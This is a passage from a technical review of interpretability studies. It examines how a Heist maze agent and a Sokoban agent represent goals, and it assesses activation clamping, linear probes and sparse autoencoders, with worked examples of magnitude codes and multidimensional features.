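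A constant can leave navigation intact because it contains no information about places. Suppose the next operation is a convolution. Adding c to all its inputs changes each output by the same amount, except near the edges of the grid:

**new output = old output + c × (sum of the filter's weights)**

Adding 4.8 to each of the 32 channels has the same effect as changing the biases of the next layer. The change is sizable, moving the activation vector at every position by 4.8 × √32, or about 27, in the direction that weights all channels equally. Testing shifts of the same length in random directions would show whether that direction is special or whether any large enough shift makes the agent give up its preference for blue.

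The researchers suggest that a positive shift makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and green is next. That fits the switch to green in conv4a, but it doesn't explain why a negative shift in the same layer leads to red, the last key in the order. The researchers are unsure about this and mention a possible "wraparound effect".

In another experiment, the researchers used a maze with all four entities at the ends of different arms and clamped one channel at a time, at a single position, to a range of values. Different values in the same channel sent the agent to different entities, which is the most direct support for the idea that the activation level specifies the target. However, most of the successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the experiment shows how the later layers respond to values that the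 agent almost never produces in play.

### Marking the unfinished parts of the maze

The researchers also tracked the channels through whole games without intervening. In the channels that varied most, the average value rose sharply each time the agent collected an entity. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end. The channel's map has strongly negative values along the corridors that the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects an entity, the values around it rise to nearly zero, which raises the average. The researchers call this pattern spatial gating.

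An average over the map depends on both the level at marked positions and the area they cover, so a change in the average could come from either. If every marked position in channel 18 held −20 and all others held zero, the average would be −12.6 with 63 percent of the map marked and −0.8 with 4 percent marked.

To test whether the marks affect behaviour, the researchers clamped activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the entity in the remaining arm in every test. When they shuffled the entities between the arms, it avoided the clamped regions whichever entities were there. They then removed unneeded channels from the intervention one by one, until 13 of the 32 remained. Clamping these 13 still worked every time, but leaving out one of them lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent.

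Zero is a normal value for these channels, so this is stronger evidence than the experiments with extreme values. It shows that the agent needs something in those 13 channels to enter a region. That could be a mark for "still to visit", as the researchers conclude, but clamping also erases anything else the channels represent there, including the corridor and the key. An agent without that information would also avoid the region. Mini and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the activations: the agent often behaved as though there was no cheese at that location.

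Most of these results come from one of the 60 checkpoints that the researchers saved during training. They found the same spatial gating at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. The findings about channel 18 and the set of 13 therefore describe one snapshot of a small network in one game. The researchers note that a full-size network might solve Heist differently.

### What linear probes read from each layer

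The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which entity the agent had to collect next and which direction it had to move.

| Layer | Direction of movement | Next entity |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, because the four answers are equally common. The researchers interpret the table as evidence that the convolutional layers identify the goal and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turn it into a movement. The first part fits the numbers well, but the second is less clear because a probe on conv3a already predicts the direction slightly better than one on fc1.

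The first row is puzzling because single channels in conv1a detect entities well: five detect the blue key with more than 90 percent accuracy, five the red key, and three the gem. A probe on the whole layer could use only those channels. In ordinary play the agent collects the blue key first, so if a blue key is in the image, it is the next target. Much of the answer is therefore present in conv1a. The researchers suggest that the network first detects entities in separate channels and doesn't combine them into a form that a linear probe can read until conv2a. A simpler possibility is that the probe failed to learn. The first layer usually has the largest grid, so a probe on it has the most weights to fit and can easily overfit.

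The 21.1 percent score in the last row is open to a similar doubt. If the policy computes its action from fc3, then fc3 must still encode the direction of movement in some form, and the probe failed to find it. But fc3 may instead compute something else, such as the estimate of future reward that PPO trains alongside the policy.

A probe can predict the next target with 99.3 percent accuracy from which keys are still in the image. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the network represents the target, since it may represent the remaining keys without representing any of them as the target.

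### Target, number remaining or colour?

In ordinary play, the target, the number of entities remaining and the colours in the image all change at once. On a level with three keys, the agent starts with four entities to collect, and its first target is the blue key. When it picks up that key, three entities remain, the target becomes the green key, and the blue key disappears from the image. The upward jumps in the channels could reflect any of these changes.

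The T-shaped maze always contained one entity, so the number of visible entities can't explain the different levels. This rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. The network could still have learned to associate each entity with a stage of the game, since an image with a red key but no blue or green one occurs only late in a level.

Ordinary levels offer a better test because some have fewer than three keys. The keys always come in the same order, so a level with one key should have a blue one. The blue key is then next on both a one-key and a three-key level, but two entities remain on the one-key level and four on the other. A channel that represents the target should have similar activation in both cases, while one that represents the amount of work left should differ. The researchers would also have to match the two kinds of maze for size and unexplored area.

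The experiment in the T-shaped maze doesn't control for colour. A filter that detects any coloured object will respond at a different level to each colour unless its weights cancel the difference. For example, a filter might multiply a pixel's red, green and blue values by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and add them up. A pure blue pixel then gives 1.0, a yellow one 0.7, a green one 0.5 and a red one 0.2. The four entities therefore produce four levels in one channel for reasons unrelated to goals. Later layers could inherit these differences. Hilton and colleagues found that the early layers of their CoinRun agent mostly detected memorised arrangements of colours, and the detectors in conv1a suggest that something similar happens in Heist.

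Researchers could test whether a channel encodes the next target or only colour by keeping one entity fixed and changing its role. They could record the activations around the green key in an image with both keys, delete the blue key, and record them again. The green key looks the same in both images but is the next target only in the second. A change in the activations around it would be evidence that the channel encodes the target. The reported jump in channel 18 occurs around the entity that the agent has just collected, and a map of the objects and corridors still to visit would produce that jump without representing which object is next.

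The clamping results also fit such a map better than a code for particular targets, because the agent avoided the clamped regions whichever entity they contained. The offsets show that the overall level of a layer can change which entity the agent pursues, but the researchers caution that the agent may not use these levels to choose between entities in normal play.

### What happens to the negative values

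An average of −12.6 can't come from activations recorded after a ReLU, so the recorded values must come from before one, or from a place without one. The explanation of spatial gating depends on which operation comes next. The table compares three possibilities for a position that holds −12.6, one that holds −0.8, and one clamped to zero:

| Next operation | −12.6 becomes | −0.8 becomes | 0 becomes |
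|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution with no ReLU before it | −12.6 × weight | −0.8 × weight | 0 |
| L2 pooling | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

If a ReLU comes next, the later layers receive the same zero from an unvisited corridor, a visited one and a clamped one. A researcher could see the negative marks, but they would have no effect on the agent. Clamping could then work only by removing positive activations in the same regions, and those activations would be the real signal. The offsets could still work, because adding 4.8 makes every value between −4.8 and 0 positive, and subtracting 5.8 removes every positive value below 5.8.

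Without a ReLU, the negative values reach the next layer at full strength, and the researchers' account can be right as it stands. L2 pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small block of neighbouring values with the square root of the average of their squares. It keeps the size of an activation and discards its sign, so a strongly negative mark becomes a strong positive signal (the table assumes that all the values in a block are equal). It could even produce a kind of wraparound, in which a positive and a negative offset give the same result. For example, an activation of 0.5 becomes 5.3 after an offset of +4.8 and −5.3 after an offset of −5.8, and both pool to 5.3.

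One more clamping experiment, setting only the negative activations in a region to zero, would distinguish the ReLU case from the other two. If a ReLU comes next, the agent's action scores will not change. If the agent still avoids the region, the negative values help determine where it goes.

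## Did sparse autoencoders on the same layers find anything different?

The Heist researchers trained SAEs on two of the agent's layers to find out why all four entities use the same channels. They expected each entity to have its own latents, but found that the entities shared latents too. If each entity had its own direction, and the directions overlapped because the layer stores its features in superposition, an SAE should have separated them. Shared latents would be expected if the network represents every entity in the same way and varies only the activation level, because there would then be no separate directions to find. The researchers concluded that the sharing was not polysemanticity.

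This conclusion should be read more narrowly, because a channel that responds to four entities can be polysemantic whatever the cause. The researchers seem to reject the idea that entities share channels because the network compresses separate directions into them. An SAE should also be able to separate orthogonal directions that don't line up with the channels, so shared latents would be evidence against that arrangement too.

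A layer could also have both shared and separate directions. Suppose every entity activates a common direction, meaning "there is something to collect here", with strength 5, and a direction of its own with strength 1. If these directions are at right angles, the common part makes up 25/26, or 96 percent, of the squared length of each entity's activation. The channels would respond to all the entities in much the same way, but an SAE could find one shared latent and four separate ones. Finding shared latents therefore doesn't prove that there are no separate ones.

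### How well the SAEs reproduced the layers

The researchers trained five SAEs on conv3a and five on conv4a to check that the results were robust. Each SAE for conv4a had 128 latents, an expansion factor of four. They used an L1 penalty with the warm-up and direction lengths from Conerly and colleagues' recipe.

The SAEs explained nearly 100 percent of the variance, and performance recovered was 99.6 percent in conv4a and 102 percent in conv3a. The agent's usual average reward of 9.99 suggests that the gem is worth 10 points and that this is the maximum score. If so, and if the 102 percent is a simple ratio, the original agent averaged at most 9.8 in this comparison, because 102 percent of anything more would exceed 10. An agent that failed in 2 of 100 games without the SAE and in none with it would produce this result, so the extra 2 percent probably comes from a few lost games.

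These scores make it unlikely that the latents are shared just because the SAEs lost the information that distinguishes the entities. The agent could hardly finish its levels without some of that information. But the scores are not a sensitive test of how much the SAEs kept. Only the gem earns a reward, so an agent that sometimes headed for the wrong key and then corrected itself would score just as well, provided it didn't run out of time.

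### Clamping latents in a forked maze

To compare latents with channels, the researchers repeated the single-position clamping experiment on the SAE's latents. In a forked maze with an entity at the end of each arm, they clamped one latent at a time to a range of values and recorded which entity the agent pursued.

Clamping a latent changes more than one channel, because the decoder turns the latent back into activations. If latent i would normally have the value zᵢ and the researchers set it to v, the activations at that position change as follows:

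**change from clamping latent i = (v − zᵢ) × dᵢ**

**change from clamping channel j = (v − xⱼ) × eⱼ**

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, xⱼ is the channel's normal activation, and eⱼ is the channel's direction. Both experiments therefore push the activations at one position along one direction. If a latent and a channel have the same direction, the two experiments must give the same results when the pushes are the same size.

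In conv4a, setting a single latent to different values could send the agent to different entities, much as it did with single channels. The researchers' description is slightly inconsistent: in one place they say the latents redirected the agent "toward" several entities, and in another "away from" several. The difference matters because the agent normally prefers the blue key, so a latent that only steers it away from blue could send it to whichever entity it prefers next, even if the latent has nothing to do with that entity.

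The published figure shows only the 37 most successful of the 128 latents. If "successful" refers to the number of clamps that redirected the agent, the ranking favors latents shared across entities, because a latent that works for all four entities can have up to four times as many successes as one that works only for the green key. Some of the other 91 latents could each represent a single entity, as in the mixture above, where the common latent would have the strongest effect.

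### Clamps outside the normal range

As with the channels, most of the latent values that worked were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers therefore regard the results as evidence about the structure in the network's weights rather than a reproduction of what the agent does in normal play.

Large values are common in this kind of experiment. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes fixing a latent at a large value as the way to test whether a robot's policy uses it. That is a reasonable test of whether the latent can affect behaviour at all, but the Heist researchers wanted to know whether a latent stands for one entity or several, and large values can give the wrong answer to that question.

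For example, suppose that a latent stands only for the green key and never exceeds 1 in normal play. A later layer uses its value v to compute a score for each of two keys, and the agent goes to the key with the higher score:

**green score = ReLU(v) − 2 × ReLU(v − 2)**

**blue score = 0.4 × v**

The 0.4 is the overlap between the two keys' directions in section 1. The scores come out like this:

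| Value of the latent | Green score | Blue score | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Green key |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Blue key |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | Blue key |

In normal play, v is always below 2, so ReLU(v − 2) is zero and training doesn't correct the behavior at higher values. A researcher who tried all three values would find that this latent leads to the green key at one value and the blue key at the others. The latent would look like a magnitude code, even though it represents only the green key in normal play.

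Two controls would help. One is to clamp random directions by the same amounts. If they also send the agent to different entities at different values, the result is weak evidence about channels or latents in particular. The other is to repeat the procedure on conv1a, where several single channels each detect one kind of entity. An SAE trained there should have separate latents for at least some entities, and the forked maze test should identify them. If those latents also appeared to be shared, the test could not detect separate latents.

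### Drawn to an entity or to a place

The clamp applies at a single position, and in the researchers' illustration the agent moves towards it, so the agent may be responding to the place and not to the entity there. Editing a single activation drew the cheese agent towards spots with nothing to collect, and Mini and colleagues found that this worked more reliably in the upper right of the maze.

If the same thing happens in Heist, a latent that means only "go here" would appear to work for all four entities when the researchers clamp it in each arm in turn. The values needed might still differ between entities, because the agent needs a stronger push to give up its usual preference for blue or to enter an arm it is less inclined to enter. For example, if drawing the agent to the red key takes a value of 20 and drawing it to the green key takes 12, the difference could reflect the agent's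 greater reluctance to go for red first, rather than a code in which 20 means red and 12 means green.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the clamp's position and value fixed while moving the entities between the arms. If the agent goes to the same arm every time, it is responding to the place, but if it follows the green key, the value specifies the entity. The researchers shuffled the entities when they clamped regions of the cross-shaped maze to zero, and the agent's response depended on the place.

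They do not describe repeating the zero-clamping experiment with SAE latents, although it would directly test whether the SAE offers anything new. Keeping the agent out of a region required clamping 13 of the 32 channels to zero. If clamping two or three latents had the same effect, the SAE would have gathered a signal that is spread across the channels, but if it took a dozen or more, the SAE would have made that signal no easier to isolate.

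### Evidence from normal play

The researchers also report that the latents' activation levels differed systematically between game states, as the channels' did. This result doesn't depend on clamping, so it avoids the problem of extreme values. But the differences may not be due to the entities, because the amount of maze left to visit also changes between game states.

If the researchers averaged each latent over its whole map, the average would depend on both how strongly the latent activates and how much of the map it is active over, as it does for the channels. Even a latent that is only ever on or off would then have a range of averages. The maps would be better evidence than the averages, because they would show only two values for such a latent.

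### Sparsity and decoder directions

In their summary, the researchers do not give L0 or say how similar the decoder directions were to single channels or across the five SAEs for each layer. These figures would help show whether the SAEs simply copied the channels. If the SAEs did, their latents would behave like the channels in every experiment, whether or not the layer has separate directions for the entities.

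An L0 close to the number of nonzero channels at a typical position would suggest that the SAE is copying the channels. An L0 of 3 or 4 would mean that the SAE describes the layer much more compactly than the channels do. If the entities still shared latents then, that would be evidence that they don't have separate directions.

The high variance explained suggests a light penalty, but it can't replace L0. If shrinkage reduced every variation in the reconstruction by 10 percent, the squared error would be 0.1², or 1 percent, of the variance. The SAE would still explain 99 percent, so the penalty could also have been moderate.

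Researchers need only the trained SAEs to check the decoder directions. To compare a latent with the channels, they can scale its direction to length 1 and find the largest absolute weight. The largest weight is 1 if the latent copies a single channel and typically about 0.4 for a random direction over 32 channels. To compare two SAEs, they can match each latent in one with the most similar direction in the other and calculate their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and a little over 0.4 if the directions are random and each SAE has 128 of them.

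If the five SAEs found the same directions and these differed from the channels, the shared latents would be hard to dismiss as copies of the channels. If the directions matched the channels, L0 would help show whether the SAE had copied them because there was too little sparsity pressure or because they were the sparsest description. If each SAE found different directions, the layer would have many equally good descriptions, and no single set of latents would deserve much trust. All five runs could still show entities sharing latents, but this would be less informative if any loose description of the layer gave the same result.

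### The change over time that averages revealed

According to the researchers, the SAEs and probes showed which channels respond to which entities, but not how activation levels change systematically over a game. The pattern they consider most important, the jumps in activation after each pickup, became easy to see once they plotted the channels' averages over a game.

An SAE doesn't necessarily remove the pattern. Researchers can plot the average of a latent over a game as easily as that of a channel, and the latents did differ between game states. But using an SAE doesn't lead researchers to look for changes over time. It learns from one position in one frame at a time, usually in shuffled order, so the sequence of events doesn't affect which directions it finds. Researchers often interpret a latent afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which come from scattered moments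 in different games. This would have been misleading even for the channels themselves, because the average of channel 18 is highest at the end of a game, when the negative marks that the researchers consider meaningful have almost disappeared.

The probes have a similar limitation. A probe that predicts the next entity makes one prediction per frame, and it can be right almost every time without showing that the levels it reads rise with every pickup. A probe trained to predict the number of entities remaining might have pointed to the pattern, but the researchers would have needed to think of testing for it first.

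The change can also look different in an SAE, because a latent's activation can't be negative. As channel 18's average rose over a game, a latent whose decoder direction points towards negative values of that channel would go from most active to almost inactive, so a researcher looking only for upward jumps would miss it.

The researchers recommend revisiting other networks that seem well understood and tracking simple statistics over whole tasks, in case more sophisticated tools have missed similar patterns.

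## Could a sparse autoencoder have separated targets coded by activation size?

The SAE experiment in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* relies on the premise that an SAE would learn a distinct latent for each entity if separate encodings were natural. Whether this holds depends on the training loss. The calculations below, which don't come from a published study, apply the L1 loss from section 2 to invented examples. They support the premise for entities with separate directions if the penalty is strong enough. When entities are coded by activation size, separating them does little to lower the loss.

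### Copying the channels

As section 2 noted, an SAE with 64 latents can copy a layer of 32 channels by using two latents for each channel, one for each sign:

**xⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) − ReLU(−xⱼ)**

The SAEs for conv4a had enough latents to simply copy their input. Copying reconstructs any list of 32 numbers perfectly, even random ones, so near-perfect variance explained and performance recovered don't show that an SAE has separated any mixed features. Cui and colleagues point out that the loss compares the reconstruction with the layer's activations, so it can be low even when the latents don't match the underlying features.

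A light L1 penalty barely changes this. With λ at 0.1, a channel that typically varies by 1 around zero loses only 0.25 percent of its variance to shrinkage.

### When a separate latent is cheaper

The door example in section 2 showed that the L1 penalty favours a latent along a feature's own direction over copies of the channels, by an amount that depends on λ. For a feature of strength 1 along (0.6, 0.8), copying the channels gives an L1 of 1.4 and a single latent gives 1. With λ at 0.2, the total loss after shrinkage is 0.26 for copying and 0.19 for the single latent.

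The gap shrinks with the penalty coefficient λ. At a λ of 0.002 it is only 0.0008, so a training run could easily fail to reach the lower loss. The gap also depends on how widely the feature is spread. For a feature spread evenly over 32 channels, the penalty for copying the channels is √32, or about 5.7, times the penalty for using one latent. For a feature that lies on one channel, the gap is zero because the copy is already the feature's own latent.

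When features often occur together, the sparsity penalty can favor copying the channels over using separate latents. Suppose a second feature lies along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first. When both are present at strength 1, the channels hold (1.4, 0.2), so the penalty is 1.6 for copying and 2 for two separate latents. Copying has the lower average penalty if both features are present in more than half of the inputs that contain either. This could happen with features such as walls and corridors, but not with the four possible next targets, because only one entity is next at a time.

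If each target had its own direction, spread over several channels, a sufficiently sparse SAE should give each target its own latent. The same holds for the mixture in section 4, where every entity activates a common direction with strength 5 and its own direction with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is 6 for one shared latent plus one separate latent, but √26, or about 5.1, for a single latent along the combined direction. If the two parts always occur in that ratio, the loss is lower with four separate latents that have very similar directions.

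### Three targets on one direction

Suppose the layer represents the blue, green and red keys by activations of size m = 1, 2 and 3 along one unit vector, and is zero where there is no target. A single latent with this direction reconstructs all three levels. When a target is present, the latent's L0 is 1 and its L1 is m.

If an SAE gave each key its own latent, all three latents would need the same decoder direction, because the data contain only one. Their activations would be 1 for blue, 2 for green and 3 for red. L1 would be the same as with a single latent for all three keys. L0 would stay at 1 if only one latent were active at a time, and would rise if two were active together. Reconstruction was already exact with a single latent, so the split would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity.

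A standard SAE could not separate these targets even if the loss rewarded it. Along this direction, a latent's value is ReLU(wm + b), which can only rise or only fall as m increases. A latent that is active at m = 2 must also be active at either m = 1 or m = 3, so no latent can be active only for the green key. JumpReLU has the same limitation because it only adds a threshold.

There is one exception, which depends on the decoder bias, the constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Suppose the layer holds the level at every position in the maze, and the three keys are equally common as targets. The SAE can then store the middle level in the bias and represent only departures from it:

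| Next target | Level | One latent, no bias | Bias of 2: latent for lower levels | Bias of 2: latent for higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green key | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red key | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The average L1 falls from 2 to 0.67, so this arrangement gives a lower loss. The blue and red keys now each have their own latent, and neither latent fires for the green key. A researcher could conclude that the layer encodes the keys in separate directions, although it encodes them only by magnitude along one direction. With four levels, each latent would cover two entities. If the activation is zero at most positions, the best bias along this direction is zero, and the SAE again uses one latent for all the entities.

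### What a linear probe can read from the same code

A linear probe can separate the three keys because its training uses labels. It computes a score for each key and picks the highest. These scores work:

| Level m | Blue: 0 | Green: m − 1.5 | Red: 2m − 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | Blue |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Green |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Red |

The highest-scoring target changes from blue to green at 1.5 and from green to red at 2.5, so the probe divides one direction into three ranges. The probe's 97.6 percent accuracy on conv4a is therefore compatible with either a magnitude code or separate directions.

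Researchers could tell them apart with a more restricted probe. Instead of comparing four scores, they could train a separate yes-or-no probe for each entity, with one score and one threshold. If four equally common entities lie at four levels of one direction, no threshold can isolate either of the middle two, so the probes for those two can be at most 75 percent accurate, the same as always answering no. If the entities have separate directions, all four probes can succeed.

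### A code spread over positions

The Heist SAEs process one position at a time, so they can also miss a code that depends on where an activation occurs. For example, a channel might be 1 at square P and 0 at square Q when the blue key is next, and the reverse when the green key is next.

In both cases the SAE receives one vector with a 1 and one with a 0, without their positions. One latent reconstructs all of these vectors. Its map still shows where the 1 was, so the information isn't lost, but no latent represents either key. An SAE trained on the flattened layer would receive (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are different directions, and could give each its own latent. The negative marks on the unvisited parts of the Heist maze also encode information by position.

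With an adequate penalty, the possible arrangements lead to these latents:

| How the layer marks the next target | Latents with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| A separate direction for each entity | One per entity |
| A strong common direction and a weak separate one for each entity | One per entity, with similar directions |
| Levels of one direction, at a few positions | One for all entities |
| Levels of one direction, at every position | One for low levels and one for high levels |
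| The same activations at different positions | One for all entities |

If the Heist SAEs were sparse enough, their shared latents are evidence against the layer using separate directions for different entities, whether strong or weak, but they don't show whether it distinguishes entities by activation level or by position. If the SAEs just copied the layer's channels, the result rules out none of these arrangements. We can't tell which case applies without L0, the average number of active latents per input.

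### Onion representations

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences, and their results show how a real magnitude code can work. GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position in the sequence its own channels.

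For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let the three places have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, A then becomes:

**(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1)**

The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, B. It receives that output as its next input and uses it to remove B from the hidden state, leaving (0.11, 0). The next symbol now has the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call these hidden states "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

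The swaps by magnitude described in section 1 tested this account. To change the symbol at one place, the researchers added the new symbol's vector minus the old symbol's, multiplied by a scale learned for that place. The full method succeeded in 87 percent of cases, and a control without the exponential change in scale from place to place succeeded in 21 percent.

An SAE trained on the two-symbol example could reconstruct (0.11, 1) with a latent for A at 0.11 and a latent for B at 1. The active latents would show which symbols are present, but the symbols' order would still be encoded in the sizes of the activations.

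Neither linear probes nor small nonlinear networks could decode a whole onion-coded sequence from the final hidden state in one step. The probes that succeeded removed the symbols one after another. In Heist, a linear probe decodes the next target almost perfectly, so however the agent encodes its targets, they aren't hidden from linear probes as the onion code's symbols are.

Limited space also favoured a magnitude code in the small GRUs. Giving each of 30 possible symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, far more than 64 units can keep well separated, while the onion code needs only 30. The Heist agent has four possible targets and 32 channels, so it has room for a separate direction for each target. A magnitude code there would need another explanation, perhaps that later layers can use the same weights to steer towards every target.

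In the GRUs with 1,024 units, swaps by magnitude worked 94 percent of the time, although swaps by direction worked every time. An intervention based on a magnitude code can therefore succeed in a network that has a separate set of directions for each place. Similarly, the success of the offsets and clamps that redirected the Heist agent doesn't rule out separate directions for its targets.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) models a layer as a sum of sparse linear features and a dense remainder that the SAE can't learn, and it counts onion codes as a possible part of that remainder. But levels along a single direction leave no such remainder and add no reconstruction error, because one latent reconstructs them exactly. The information is in the latent's values, so a variance explained of nearly 100 percent doesn't rule out a magnitude code.

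### Circles and spokes

Some features may need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Four targets with separate directions don't meet this definition, because only one of them is next at a time. A magnitude code doesn't meet it either, because it has only one dimension.

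To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order when reconstructed from one group. Other groups produced the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

They also tested whether language models use such circles. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did.

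The L1 penalty encourages an SAE to give each day on a circle a separate latent. A day at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 lies at (0.71, 0.71), so its L1 penalty is 1.41 with latents along the two axes but only 1 with a latent of its own. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this effect on an artificial circle, where SAEs slightly lowered their loss by covering it with many latents, each active on a small part. An SAE may do this instead of learning rarer features. The levels of a magnitude code, by contrast, all lie on one ray from zero, so using more latents for them doesn't lower the penalty.

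In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic replied to the work on circles by separating two claims that researchers had often treated as one. The first is that every feature has a single direction. The second, which he considers much more important, is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only how strongly the feature is present. He writes that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not linear in this sense. A circle can be linear in this sense, as long as the angle gives the day and the distance from zero gives the intensity.

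A code in which an activation of one unit means the blue key and two units mean the green key would break the condition on scaling, making it a more serious exception than the circles. But the levels could instead measure a single quantity, such as the agent's progress through the fixed order of keys. They would then be intensities of one feature, and a shared latent would describe them correctly. The agent's switch to the red key under a negative offset fits this second reading poorly, although the offset may have pushed the layer outside its normal range.

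Olah also suggested that if a circle is a continuous feature, "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found shifts of this kind in Mistral 7B, where "very late" moved a day's activation towards the next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted.

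The researchers also moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The stable regions extended outwards from the circle as seven spokes, and uncertainty about the day mostly changed the position along a spoke. Direction identifies the day here and size has more to do with certainty, which fits the linear view, so one latent per day would be a fair description.

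The same kind of test would be useful in Heist, where researchers could vary a channel's level in small steps within its normal range and record the action scores. Long flat stretches in the scores with sharp jumps between them would suggest that the channel uses separate levels for separate targets, while a gradual change would suggest that it encodes a single graded quantity.

### Autoencoders with larger units

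Several research teams have since changed the SAE, or the analysis of its latents, to handle multidimensional features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, an autoencoder whose basic unit is a small group of directions instead of a single direction. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) allows groups of different sizes and adds a selection rule that reduces the splitting of one feature among several groups.

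Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, keep the ordinary SAE and group its latents after training. Their method looks for latents that tend to be active together and latents that tend to exclude each other. On artificial 128-dimensional activations, each made by adding up a few known curved shapes, the groups recovered the shapes without labels. In language models, they found that SAEs often spread one shape over many latents, some specific to a small part of it and others active over much of it.

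These methods address features that an SAE divides too finely, but an SAE doesn't divide a magnitude code at all. A block with one direction is an ordinary latent. A larger block could also hold the magnitude code, but the targets would still share that block, at different points along a line. Bhalla and colleagues observe that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations, and that it remains an open question whether the SAE organises that geometry in an interpretable way. For a magnitude code, this means the latent's values still contain the levels.

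*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes a more suitable approach by interpreting ranges of a neuron's activation separately. Most of the polysemantic neurons it examined in GPT-2 had a different average activation for each concept, with limited overlap between concepts. Researchers could apply this to the Heist latents by plotting each latent's normal values separately for each next target, since the game supplies the labels. Clearly separated ranges in one latent would be consistent with a magnitude code only if no other latent changed with the target. Otherwise, the entities could still differ in direction.

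## Does the match between latents and channels hold in a Sokoban agent?

In Heist, the latents behaved much like the channels, but much of the comparison relied on clamps at extreme values. Researchers at FAR.AI compared the two more directly in an agent that plays Sokoban. They scored individual latents and channels on how well each matched the state of the game during normal play.

### The agent and its hidden state

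The player in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each level in this study is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes, four targets and walls around the edge. The agent receives an image with one coloured pixel per square. It gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

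The agent is a DRC(3,3), short for "deep repeating ConvLSTM", a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory, called the hidden state, of 32 channels on the 10-by-10 grid. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries the hidden state over to the next move. It has no built-in search algorithm or model of the rules. After two billion steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty ones.

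The second figure rose to 81.3 percent when the researchers let the network process the first image for six extra steps before moving, which suggests that the network uses those steps to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that linear probes also reveal planned moves inside agents of this type.

Each value h in the hidden state is the product of two numbers between −1 and 1:

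**h = o × tanh(c)**

Here c is a stored value for one channel and square, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and o is a gate that scales and can reverse the result. There is no ReLU between h and the next convolution, so negative values reach the later layers. It is uncertain whether they do in the Heist agent.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a channel as a detector, researchers choose a threshold and count any activation above it as a "yes". Suppose that a channel might mark targets. On a square with a target, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. On any other square, a yes is a false alarm. Precision is the share of yeses that are hits, and recall is the share of target squares that get a yes. F1 combines the two:

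**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

If the channel marks five squares as targets, and three of them are among the four actual targets, precision is 60 percent, recall is 75 percent and F1 is 67 percent. Accuracy is 97 percent, because the channel is wrong on only 3 of 100 squares. But a channel that never marked any square would still be 96 percent accurate, with a recall of zero.

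### Seven concepts in channels and latents

The SAEs are the ones from section 2 that read one square at a time, which the researchers chose partly by inspecting their latents. The search covered TopK SAEs with k at 4, 8, 12 or 16 and five learning rates. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* gives scores for seven latents from the last layer, where k was 8, and for the matching channels:

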